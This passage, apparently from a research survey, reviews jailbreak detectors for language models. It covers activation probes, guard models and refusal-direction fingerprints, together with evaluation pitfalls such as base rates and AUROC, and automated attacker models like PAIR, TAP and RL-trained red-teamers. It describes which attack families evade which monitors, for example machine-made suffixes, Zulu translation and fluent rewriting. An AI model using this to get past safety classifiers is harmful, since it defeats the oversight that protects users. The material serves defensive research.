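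A window of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer ones did worse. The attack success rate against the full probe, which read every layer, was about 1.4% on these exchanges, and versions that read fewer layers did worse. The true rate could be higher, because this was a static test and the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even after harmful text had appeared.

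### Combining a probe with an external classifier

A probe and an external classifier can catch more attacks together than either does alone if they make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues averaged the logits from pairs of classifiers. Combining the two external language models helped only modestly. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier gave the lowest attack success rate of any pair, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run.

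The likely reason is that the probe's ranking of the attacks by score differed more from the Haiku-based classifier's than the other external model's ranking did. All three had been trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. If an attacker writes in a cipher that the target model understands but a smaller guard model does not, the target's activations may still reveal the subject. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which probes defended better than language models against cipher attacks.

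The researchers chose the mixture for each pair using the same attacks they reported results on, which can make a combination look better than it is. This probably matters little for the pairing of the probe with the Haiku-based classifier, since a half-and-half average did nearly as well.

The final system uses the probe's score twice. A high score sends the exchange to the external classifier, and the program then combines their logits:

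z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −2, the result is −0.35. With a threshold of zero, the exchange would pass, because the classifier's evidence that it is harmless outweighs the probe's weaker evidence that it is harmful.

In the test on recorded attacks, a cascade that began with a probe stopped more of them than the Haiku-based classifier did alone, using about a hundredth of the compute. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, and the final system refused 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.036% for the cascade without a probe. The two systems guarded different models, so the probe may not account for all of that difference.

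### Long prompts and Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted probes that would detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These prompts can be up to about a million tokens long, and the probes they trained on short prompts often failed on long ones.

The usual linear probe averages its logits over all the tokens in a prompt. If 100 harmful tokens have logits of 5 and the other 899,900 have logits of −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a prompt with no harmful tokens. In the researchers' tests, which hid harmful requests among large amounts of computer code, this probe missed 99.13% of long attacks, compared with 13.69% of short ones. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 87.88% of the long attacks.

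Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt fixes the dilution but makes false alarms more likely in long prompts, since any one of a million harmless tokens could trigger one. One version of this approach caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts. The researchers preferred a compromise that calculates a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest of those averages. Like Anthropic's sliding window, it looks for several suspicious tokens close together.

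The table gives error rates for several of the classifiers. "Conversations" are attacks that build up over several turns, and "rewritten attacks" are requests that another model has worked into a story.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Conversations missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over prompt | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
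| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 35.50% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as using the new design but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Activations from prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the memory of Google's chips, so the training program had to keep moving them in and out.

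The new design solved the length problem but still missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and more than two-fifths of the rewritten ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on both, but still missed a fifth of the rewritten attacks. The probes missed this many partly because the researchers chose each probe's threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but raise more false alarms for programmers.

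The best probes came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of prompts where the probe was least certain to Gemini produced a lower error rate than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. Google has used these findings in probes for its public Gemini services. Anthropic has also extended its use of probes beyond weapons. Its announcement of Claude Opus 4.6 describes six new probes for tracking misuse in cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), the company acknowledges that its new cyber safeguards will cause friction for legitimate security researchers.

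### Comparing patterns of refusal

Google's and Anthropic's probes learn from labelled attacks. Another approach needs no examples of jailbreaks because it measures the model's internal activity on normal prompts and flags prompts that produce unusual activity. Derya and Sunar (2026) propose one such detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), in *Revisiting JBShield*.

RTV relies on a finding by Arditi and colleagues about refusal in 13 open chat models. They subtracted the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, which gave a list of numbers called the refusal direction. Adding it to a model's activations made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful ones.

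RTV calculates the refusal direction at three layers of Meta's Llama-3-8B. For each of the last five tokens in a prompt, it then measures how closely the activations at each layer point along that direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. This gives 15 numbers, which Derya and Sunar call a fingerprint. They collected fingerprints from 100 harmless and 100 openly harmful prompts, and measured a new prompt's distance from each group:

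d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here f is the new fingerprint, μ is the group's average, and Σ describes how much the 15 numbers vary and how they vary together. With only one number, d would be the number of standard deviations from the average. Suppose harmless prompts averaged 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and harmful prompts averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A prompt at 0.4 would be six standard deviations from the harmless average and three from the harmful average.

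RTV takes the smaller of the two distances and flags the prompt if it is too large. It does not flag an openly harmful prompt, which resembles the harmful group, and leaves the model to refuse it. A jailbreak should resemble neither group, because it contains a harmful request but weakens the model's refusal. Derya and Sunar saw this pattern in attacks that a program had found using the model's internals. At layer 18 the attacks' fingerprints lay between the two groups, and by layer 32 they had moved towards the harmful one.

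With a threshold intended to flag 5% of normal prompts, RTV caught all 164 of these attacks. An earlier detector, JBShield, caught almost none, unsurprisingly, since the researchers had designed the attacks to beat it. On nine standard kinds of attack, with 50 prompts each, RTV caught every prompt for five kinds and 96% for a sixth. It caught only 58% for PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites the request in fluent language. JBShield caught 77%, but it needs 30 examples of each kind of attack in advance.

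RTV has trouble detecting fluently rewritten attacks because they produce activations close to those of harmless prompts. This is a serious weakness, since such attacks need no access to the model's internals. RTV's 5% false-alarm rate is also far too high for a busy chatbot, at a hundred times the share of traffic that Anthropic's final system refused. Derya and Sunar tested RTV on only one model.

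### Access, retraining and unfamiliar data

All of these detectors need the target model's activations. Developers can read them in their own models, and so can anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights. A company building on someone else's closed model usually receives only text, so it has to use a guard model or rely on the developer's probes.

A probe also works only with the model it was trained for, because another model will represent the same ideas with different activations. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026), which introduces a probe for dangerous instructions to robots, fits a new probe to each model and tests every layer to find the one that works best. Each fit takes little compute, but a developer has to repeat it and check the result whenever the model changes, while an external classifier can stay in place.

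Unfamiliar data is a more serious problem, and even short prompts can cause it. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes for three open models on plainly worded prompts, using only the activations at each prompt's last token. The probes were then tested on new harmful requests, both in plain form and inside known jailbreak templates. They caught about 95% of the plain requests, but with the templates they caught only 87% for Mistral-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B and 64% for OLMo3-7B. They also flagged 23% to 36% of harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous, so lowering the threshold to catch more jailbreaks was not an attractive option.

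Making the probes larger did not reliably help either. The missing information was mostly at earlier tokens and had faded by the last one. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed jailbreaks, and in all of them the same probe gave a high score when applied to the request itself. Taking the highest score from any token caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless prompt.

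A method that followed the activations through the whole prompt did better. It compared the sequence of activations with sequences typical of harmful and harmless prompts, and caught 97% to 98% of jailbreaks while flagging 6% to 15% of harmless prompts. Doda presents the method as a way to diagnose the failure, and did not test it against attackers who adapt.

A probe can also learn to recognise where its training examples came from. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested this by giving two probes prompts from two harmless collections, which a detector of harm should not be able to tell apart. It measured the chance that a randomly chosen prompt from one group would score higher than one from the other, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The probe on an early layer reached 0.866 when separating the two harmless collections, but only 0.643 when separating harmful prompts from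 harmless ones. The probe on a middle layer reached 0.933 for detecting harm, but still 0.792 for separating the harmless collections. It blocked 89 of 100 plainly harmful prompts and none of 300 that attackers had adapted to evade detection.

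## Measuring a classifier: missed attacks and false alarms

A classifier can miss an attack or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless exchange. Developers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so a figure for either one means little on its own.

### The main measures

For a given threshold, the score at which a program flags an exchange, researchers describe the results with three rates:

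detection rate = attacks flagged / all attacks

false-positive rate = harmless exchanges flagged / all harmless exchanges

precision = attacks flagged / everything flagged

A classifier can have a low false-positive rate simply because it flags very little. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts and JBShield rejected only one, but the paper attributes JBShield's low figure to more permissive rules rather than better judgement. Llama Guard 4 shows the same pattern across two papers. It flagged just 0.1% of the harmless prompts in *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a paper on a rival defence, but caught only 64% of harmful requests in *RealGuard*. Its accuracy in *RealGuard*, meaning the share of all requests it labelled correctly, was still 84% because it did much better on the harmless ones.

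Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

A classifier can have a high AUROC and still be useless for detection. Suppose a tester has 1,000 harmless prompts, and every attack scores higher than 940 of them but lower than the other 60. The AUROC is 0.94, but to catch any attack, the threshold must be below the scores of those 60 harmless prompts. The classifier would then flag at least 6% of harmless traffic, so an operator who can accept only 5% would catch no attacks.

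### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are attacks. Its classifier has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's latest published system refuses. It catches 95 of the attacks and also flags about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless exchanges. So 95 of about 5,095 flags are real attacks, a precision of 1.9%.

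The general formula, where r is the share of traffic that is an attack, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, is

precision = r × D / [r × D + (1 − r) × F]

Catching the last five attacks would raise precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half the flags to mark real attacks.

Test sets hide this problem because they contain a far higher share of attacks than live traffic does. If half of the test cases were attacks, the same classifier would have a precision above 99.9% and an F1 score of 97.4. On the live traffic described above, its F1 score would be 3.7.

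This happens in published results. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 99.03% precision for its guard model on the WildJailbreak test set, although the guard flagged 9.05% of the harmless prompts. For both figures to hold, the set must contain more than nine attacks for every harmless prompt. If the guard flagged harmless prompts at the same rate in the service above, it would raise roughly 9,400 false alarms for each attack it caught. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify than WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, but it would have to be vastly easier for the reported precision to be meaningful there.

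Detectors of prompt injection have the same problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) looked at eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. One detector they trained had an AUROC of 0.879. When attacks made up 2% of cases, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each attack it caught. By the formula above, the same detector would have a precision of about 80% if half the cases were attacks. Changing only the share of difficult harmless cases also moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

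Whether 1.9% precision is acceptable depends on what the operator does with a flag. If the program just blocks flagged exchanges, it stops 95 out of 100 attacks and refuses one in 2,000 harmless exchanges, which is annoying but does little harm.

Human review is much harder to sustain. Reviewers would read about 54 flagged exchanges for every attack they found, and reviewing all the flagged exchanges would take about 425 hours at five minutes each. A second classifier can filter them first. If it caught 95% of the remaining attacks and flagged 1% of the false alarms, about 90 attacks and 50 harmless exchanges would be left, and reviewers would spend most of their time on real attacks. That estimate is optimistic, because two classifiers trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

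Banning every flagged account would be unjustifiable, because if each exchange came from a different user, the operator would ban about 5,000 innocent people to remove 95 attackers. Waiting for several flags on one account helps, but some users trigger more false alarms than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised false alarms more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, so a working chemist could be flagged several times in an ordinary week.

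### Internal detectors under strict limits

The most thorough test of these issues for detectors that read a model's internals comes from Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*. They tested four such detectors on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts.
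- GradSafe compares gradients, the adjustments that training on a prompt would make to the model's weights, with those for known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations.
- The linear probe learns from MTK's 1,600 reference prompts.

One detector, included for comparison, does not use the model's activations. It measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model.

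The attacks came from twelve published families, and none were adapted to the detectors. Some add a machine-generated suffix to the request, some translate it into Zulu, and others split it into parts, argue for it persuasively or have an attacker model rewrite it. The set also includes jailbreaks that people had used in the wild.

The researchers first examined calibration, which means choosing the threshold. They set each threshold so that it flagged 5% of a set of harmless prompts, the false-positive budget. One set was 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions people wrote for training models. The other two were about 1,000 prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain messages from real chatbot users.

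Thresholds set on Dolly prompts produced too many false alarms on real users' messages. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model, which is 2.3 to 5.4 times its false-alarm budget. On WildChat, the detectors exceeded the budget in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Chance error from calibrating on only 200 prompts would rarely push the rate above about 9%, and most of the combinations were above that. MTK raised fewer false alarms when the researchers calibrated it on equally small samples of ToxicChat, so the problem was the kind of prompt used for calibration rather than the number.

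Calibrating on ToxicChat brought the false alarm rate close to 5% but lowered detection sharply. For MTK on Llama-2, the average detection rate across the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The table shows MTK's results after calibration for six families and the average of all twelve. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the detection rate.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
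|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-made suffix (SAA) | 0.942 / 11.4% | 0.918 / 0.2% | 0.981 / 100% | 0.850 / 2.6% |
| Translation into Zulu | 0.902 / 3.4% | 0.975 / 75.2% | 0.958 / 68.8% | 0.866 / 10.8% |
| Evolved templates (AutoDAN) | 0.969 / 93.6% | 0.984 / 95.6% | 0.925 / 10.8% | 0.961 / 74.4% |
| Split requests (DrAttack) | 0.922 / 58.4% | 0.960 / 86.2% | 0.928 / 12.4% | 0.957 / 78.8% |
| Jailbreaks found in the wild | 0.981 / 96.3% | 0.982 / 93.8% | 0.985 / 93.8% | 0.936 / 72.5% |
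| Rewriting by an attacker model (PAIR) | 0.936 / 76.8% | 0.956 / 82.8% | 0.977 / 90.6% | 0.939 / 72.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 0.935 / 57.0% | 0.962 / 74.2% | 0.943 / 60.8% | 0.912 / 55.4% |

Nearly every AUROC here is above 0.85, but the share of attacks caught ranges from almost none to all. SAA on Llama-2 closely resembles the invented example with 1,000 prompts. MTK caught 11.4% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Their scores fall in a narrow band just below the threshold.

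The published SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, so the researchers built a new set with 850 different requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% of these prompts on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. With the suffixes removed, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%, so the suffixes caused most of the misses.

Results were worse when the budget was 1%. This table gives each detector's range across the four models, averaged over the attack families.

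| Detector | AUROC | Detection, 5% budget | Detection, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.912–0.962 | 55.4–74.2% | 12.5–36.9% |
| GradSafe | 0.786–0.947 | 35.0–69.7% | 17.8–22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591–0.930 | 8.5–52.9% | 0.8–26.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.881–0.950 | 40.3–70.5% | 18.8–41.6% |
| Perplexity | 0.521–0.595 | 12.1–25.2% | 8.5–17.1% |

Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to some of the models, and they warn against treating the results as a ranking. On Llama-2, with false alarms capped at 1%, the perplexity detector caught 17.1% of attacks and MTK caught 12.5%, even though MTK's AUROC was much higher (0.935 versus 0.574). The perplexity detector is nearly useless against fluent attacks, but it caught every SAA attack on three of the four models because the suffixes look so odd.

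This is a good argument for reporting the detection rate for each family of attack. An attacker can pick the family that works, so an average detection rate of 57% overstates an operator's protection if the detector misses almost every request in Zulu.

Fixing one weakness can also create others. The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with prompts in the style of SAA. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, average detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of SAA fell too. Detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random set of reference prompts, so the 100% in the table reflects one draw. The random settings that MTK's developers published ranked first or second out of about 50 by average AUROC. Tehabsim and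 colleagues draw no conclusion about the reason, but anyone relying on a single published setting should expect somewhat worse results.

They recommend that developers publish the false-positive rate they observe on realistic traffic, along with the detection rate for each attack family at a stated false-positive budget, preferably 1%. Even 1% is high for a large chatbot, since it would mean 100,000 false alarms in the service with 10 million exchanges. The study couldn't have tested a budget of 0.05%, because it measured false alarms on 500 prompts at a time. A tester who sees no false alarms in n harmless prompts can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a rate is below 0.05% therefore takes at least 6,000 harmless prompts, and more if any trigger the classifier.

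The detectors' real performance is probably worse than these figures, since none of the attackers knew about the detectors. But the study counted attack prompts whether or not they would have produced harmful answers, so some of the missed attacks may have done no damage.

### Where the harmless examples come from

Public chat logs are the usual substitute for a company's own traffic. They contain the typos, fragments and odd requests that collections like Dolly lack, but also some jailbreak attempts, so researchers have to remove those or accept some wrong labels. Software assigned the harmless labels that Tehabsim and colleagues used for WildChat.

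The best-known test sets for over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests that look dangerous, are XSTest and OR-Bench. They include many harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Because they deliberately concentrate the hardest cases, a guard's false-alarm rate on them is not an estimate of how many customers it would wrongly block.

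*PGuard* reports that different versions of its guard flagged about 6% to 15% of user prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench, compared with 3.7% to 5.1% of text prompts from real harmless traffic. On real traffic that mixed text with other media, they flagged only 0.1% to 0.6%, so the false-alarm rate on one product's traffic is a poor guide to the rate on another's.

A developer can also train a guard to pass an over-refusal test without reducing false alarms more broadly. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested prompt-injection detectors, including one with an F1 score above 98 on ordinary test data. That detector still flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on test prompts constructed in a similar way, but left many on the public prompts.

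Shire and Kim also tried every threshold for three detector designs, but none kept F1 at 95 or above while flagging no more than 10% of the public prompts. The detectors seem to have learned to associate security language with attacks, so they give harmless and harmful prompts about security similar scores.

Testing a classifier on production traffic, meaning a company's actual customer conversations, avoids most of these problems. But these conversations are private, so outsiders can rarely check the results, and nobody knows exactly which ones are attacks.

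### Anthropic's two production figures

Anthropic's figures of 0.38% and 0.05% both come from production traffic but measure different things. The 0.38% figure is a percentage-point increase in refusals, which Sharma and colleagues measured on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic said in its post about the work that the increase was not statistically significant.

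The 0.05% is a flag rate, the share of all queries that the classifiers would refuse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured it from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score live traffic without affecting users. They describe it as substantially lower than the earlier 0.38%, and Anthropic's announcement also presents the new system as refusing much less.

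The new system may well refuse less, but dividing one figure by the other would misstate the improvement. The newer figure is a flag rate, so it looks worse because it includes queries that Claude would have refused anyway. The older figure is inflated too, because it counts conversations, and a conversation with many queries has more chances to trigger a refusal. The older classifiers also covered only chemical weapons, while the newer ones cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons too. When Sharma and colleagues used their improved method with a policy covering all four, the false-positive rate on production traffic was about 1.74%.

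Cunningham, Wei and colleagues provide a better comparison in the same paper. Their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the final system refused 0.050%, about a third less. The single-exchange classifier refused even less, 0.038%. The comparison is still approximate because these systems guarded different models.

The researchers also set the older design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public chat log, and both refused less than that in production. For Anthropic, at least, WildChat overestimated the false alarms that customers would see.

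### Guard models compared, in English and other languages

Two guard models can have almost the same F1 score and very different false-positive rates. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a computer chip for language models, includes the developers' test of their own 4-billion-parameter guard against other guards on 72,229 items in six languages. Their guard came within one F1 point of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on prompts and replies, both in English and in the other five languages. But it flagged only 9.8% of harmless content, less than half the rate of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. The rates for gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard ranged from 17.8% to 29.2%.

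Guards often do somewhat worse in languages other than English. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports an F1 score of 87.1 for its multilingual guard on English replies and an average of 83.1 over 17 languages including English.

A larger gap appears when researchers write the test in each language instead of translating it. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from 17 regulatory sources and used language models to write harmful and harmless requests in 13 language settings. They then disguised the harmful requests as professional or bureaucratic enquiries, and finally added text designed to fool a guard. The table shows results for some of the guards and each one's average F1 score on six older multilingual benchmarks.

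| Guard model | Plain harmful requests caught | Plain harmless requests flagged | Disguised requests caught | Disguised requests with added attack caught | Average F1, older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion) | 46% | 46% | 47% | 44% | 43 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 30% | 4% | 16% | 19% | 55 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 44% | 6% | 4% | 3% | 69 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (8 billion) | 59% | 16% | 14% | 17% | 76 |
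| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) | 94% | 27% | 72% | 43% | 71 |
| BabelGuard (7 billion) | 99% | 6% | 97% | 92% | 82 |

The smallest Llama Guard flagged harmful and harmless requests equally often, so its labels did not help tell them apart here. Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest guards on ordinary chat data, caught almost none of the disguised requests.

Language is only part of the reason. The benchmark follows regional rules that most of these guards never learned, while gpt-oss-safeguard and BabelGuard received the relevant rule with each request. The researchers also built BabelGuard themselves and trained it on data from the same source as the benchmark. The labels are uncertain too, since human annotators agreed with them 81.6% of the time on average.

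Language can also affect whether a classifier tends to miss attacks or raise false alarms. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guards for AI agents outside English and found that open models with 17 to 30 billion parameters tended to block too much, while the guards that blocked too little all had fewer than 10 billion. Tests in English revealed neither problem. A developer could try setting a separate threshold for each language or translating every request before checking it, but the study didn't test these remedies.

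## Language models trained or prompted to find jailbreaks

An attacker model writes new jailbreaks, whereas a static test reuses existing ones. The attacker usually works in a loop. It proposes an attack for a given goal, a judge scores the target's reply, and the score, sometimes along with the reply, influences the next attack.

Designs differ mainly in what the feedback changes, and in how much of it they need.

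| Design | What the feedback changes | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|
| Generation and filtering | Which attacks the tester keeps | One score per reply |
| Refinement by a prompted model | The text in the attacker's prompt | The reply and a score |
| Reinforcement learning | The attacker's weights | Scores for a large number of replies |
| Search over attack programs | The code that produces the attacks | Success rates by technique and target, with sample replies |
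| Self-play | The weights of both attacker and target | A score for each side, and the ability to retrain the target |

An outsider with black-box access can get the feedback for every design except self-play.

### Generation and filtering

The simplest attacker writes all its questions without seeing any replies. Perez and colleagues used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, to test a chatbot built on the same model. They gave the attacker the opening line of a list of questions and had it generate half a million questions. A classifier with 1.4 billion parameters flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%, as offensive.

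The chatbot had a prompt to guide its behaviour but no refusal training, so these failures were not strictly jailbreaks. The same method works for any harm that a classifier can recognise.

Filtering is effective when failures are common, because machine-written questions cost very little, but it is much less effective when failures are rare. If only one question in a million drew a harmful reply, there would be a 61% chance that none of half a million questions drew one.

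Perez and colleagues therefore tried using the first batch of questions to write better ones. In one method, they put five earlier questions in the attacker's prompt as examples, choosing each with probability proportional to e^(r/0.1), where r is the classifier's score for the reply. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reply scored 0.1. In another method, they fine-tuned the attacker on the questions that had drawn offensive replies. Both methods drew offensive replies at similar rates, and more often than the original prompt did, but fine-tuning made the questions more alike.

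### Refinement by a prompted model

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacker that reads the target's replies and uses them to adjust its next attempt.

PAIR instructs an ordinary chat model, the attacker, to persuade the target through logical argument, an appeal to authority or role-play. After each attempt, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict. If the attempt failed, the attacker receives its own prompt, the reply and the verdict, then writes a short assessment and a new prompt. The attacker keeps the whole history, but the target receives each prompt as a new conversation, so earlier failures do not affect its answer.

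For each goal, the researchers ran 30 of these exchanges with up to three attempts in each, or 90 queries at most. They tested PAIR on 100 goals from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests. PAIR succeeded on 88% of goals against the open model Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini-Pro and 48% against GPT-4. It succeeded on 4% against Llama-2 and none against Claude 2.

The "twenty queries" in the paper's title can mislead because it leaves out the goals on which PAIR failed. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took 23.7 queries on average, but if each failure used all 90 queries, PAIR needed about 121 queries for every jailbreak it found. That is still far fewer than the about 256,000 queries per goal used by GCG, a white-box method that searches for gibberish strings.

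*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR from a single line of attempts to a tree. In each round of the method, called TAP, the attacker writes several variations of each remaining prompt. An evaluator model discards the variations that look unlikely to work, and the rest go to the target. If none succeeds, the evaluator scores the replies and keeps the best prompts for the next round.

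TAP succeeded on 90% of goals against GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries. PAIR managed 60% with 37.7 queries on the same goals. (Chao and colleagues' lower figure for GPT-4 comes from different goals and a different judge.)

Most of the extra success comes from branching. When the attacker wrote only one variation at a time, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Discarding weak variations mainly reduces the number of queries. Without that step, the success rate stayed within 12 points of the full method's, but the number of queries nearly doubled.

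All these target models are several generations old, so the percentages don't show how well current models resist attack. However, researchers still use PAIR and TAP as baselines. The results vary a great deal with the attacker model and settings.

### Reinforcement learning and the reward for novelty

A prompted attacker starts over with each goal because its weights stay the same. In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes many attacks, a program calculates a reward for each, and training changes the attacker's weights to make attacks like the highly rewarded ones more likely.

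If the reward depends only on success, training tends to produce an attacker that repeats itself. Researchers can counter this by adding a term for novelty:

reward = success + λ × novelty

Here λ is a weight that the researchers choose. Suppose an attacker can use two kinds of attack. Kind A works 60% of the time and kind B works 50% of the time. If the attacker uses A for a share p of its attempts, its average success is

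0.6p + 0.5(1 − p)

This is highest when p is 1, so rewarding only success trains the attacker to use only A. The developer then doesn't learn about the weakness that B exploits, which may need a separate fix.

If an attack's novelty is the share of past attacks of a different kind, and λ is 0.5, an attacker that has used only A earns 0.6 for another A and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 for a B. Training therefore shifts it towards B. The two kinds earn the same reward, 0.8, when the attacker uses A for 60% of its attempts and B for 40%.

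The novelty weight λ has to be chosen carefully. With λ at 0.5, a third kind of attack that never works would get a reward of at most 0.5, so the attacker would not use it. With λ at 2, the reward for novelty would be so large that the attacker would use it in 15% of its attempts.

Perez and colleagues saw this repetition in practice. Their most aggressive reinforcement-learning attacker got offensive replies to more than 40% of its questions, over ten times the rate with the original prompt. But 78% of the questions contained the same word, because the attacker had converged on variations of one hypothetical question. To prevent this, the researchers had included a penalty for straying from the starting model's choice of words. A stronger penalty preserved more variety but lowered the success rate.

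### Curiosity-driven attackers

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, rewarded novelty directly. Their attacker's reward for an attack x that draws a reply y is

reward = R(y) − β × KL − λ₀ × log π(x) + λ₁ × B₁(x) + λ₂ × B₂(x)

R(y) is a classifier's score for how toxic the reply is. KL measures how far the attacker's choice of words has moved from the original model's, and subtracting it discourages gibberish. π(x) is the probability the attacker assigns to its own attack, so the third term rewards randomness.

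The last two terms measure how novel the attack is compared with every earlier attack since training began. B₁ is lower when the attack shares more short sequences of words with those attacks, and B₂ is lower when its meaning is closer to theirs.

Randomness without this record of past attacks produced much less variety than the full method. Rewarding randomness alone slightly increased variety in meaning but not in wording, and making the attacker choose its words more randomly helped somewhat. Without the record, an attacker can easily return to the same few ideas. An earlier method rewarded variety in the target's replies instead. It also produced less varied attacks than the full method, because old attacks can still draw varied replies.

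Training for novelty did not reduce the attacker's success rate. When the target's task was to continue film reviews, the curious attacker elicited toxic text about as often as attackers trained without the novelty terms. Against two instruction-following models, it succeeded more often, probably because it explored enough to find attacks that the other attackers missed.

In the researchers' best-known result, an attacker based on GPT-2, with only 137 million parameters, found 196 prompts that drew "toxic" replies from Llama-2-7B, a model with extensive safety training. The result is weaker than it sounds, because a classifier decided which replies were toxic, and the four examples in the main text look harmless. An attacker learns to elicit whatever the classifier rewards, including replies it mislabels as toxic. In the example with the highest toxicity score, 94%, Llama-2 politely told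 the user that becoming a doctor was unrealistic because the user was a language model.

### Jailbreak-R1

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a different rule for novelty:

reward = 1 + diversity, if the attack succeeds

reward = 0, if it fails

The diversity term, which runs from 0 to 1, ranks each attack by how much it differs from the others that the attacker wrote for the same goal in the same round. A failed attack gets no reward, however original it is. Because the term compares attacks only within a round, an attacker could write the same varied set every round without losing any reward. Hong and colleagues' reward does not have this gap.

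Another difficulty with rewarding only successful attacks is that the attacker learns nothing from a group in which every attack fails, because the training method compares each attack's reward with the group's average. If 1% of attacks succeed, a group of eight has a 92% chance of containing no successes.

Guo and colleagues addressed this by training the attacker in three stages. They first fine-tuned it on about 2,000 examples that combined known jailbreak strategies with written reasoning. In a warm-up stage, they then rewarded it for staying on the goal and for variety, whether or not its attacks worked. Finally, they had it attack three weakened versions of the target, starting with the weakest, which they had made by training the target on harmful text. If 30% of attacks succeed against a weakened target, the chance that a group of eight contains no success falls to about 6%.

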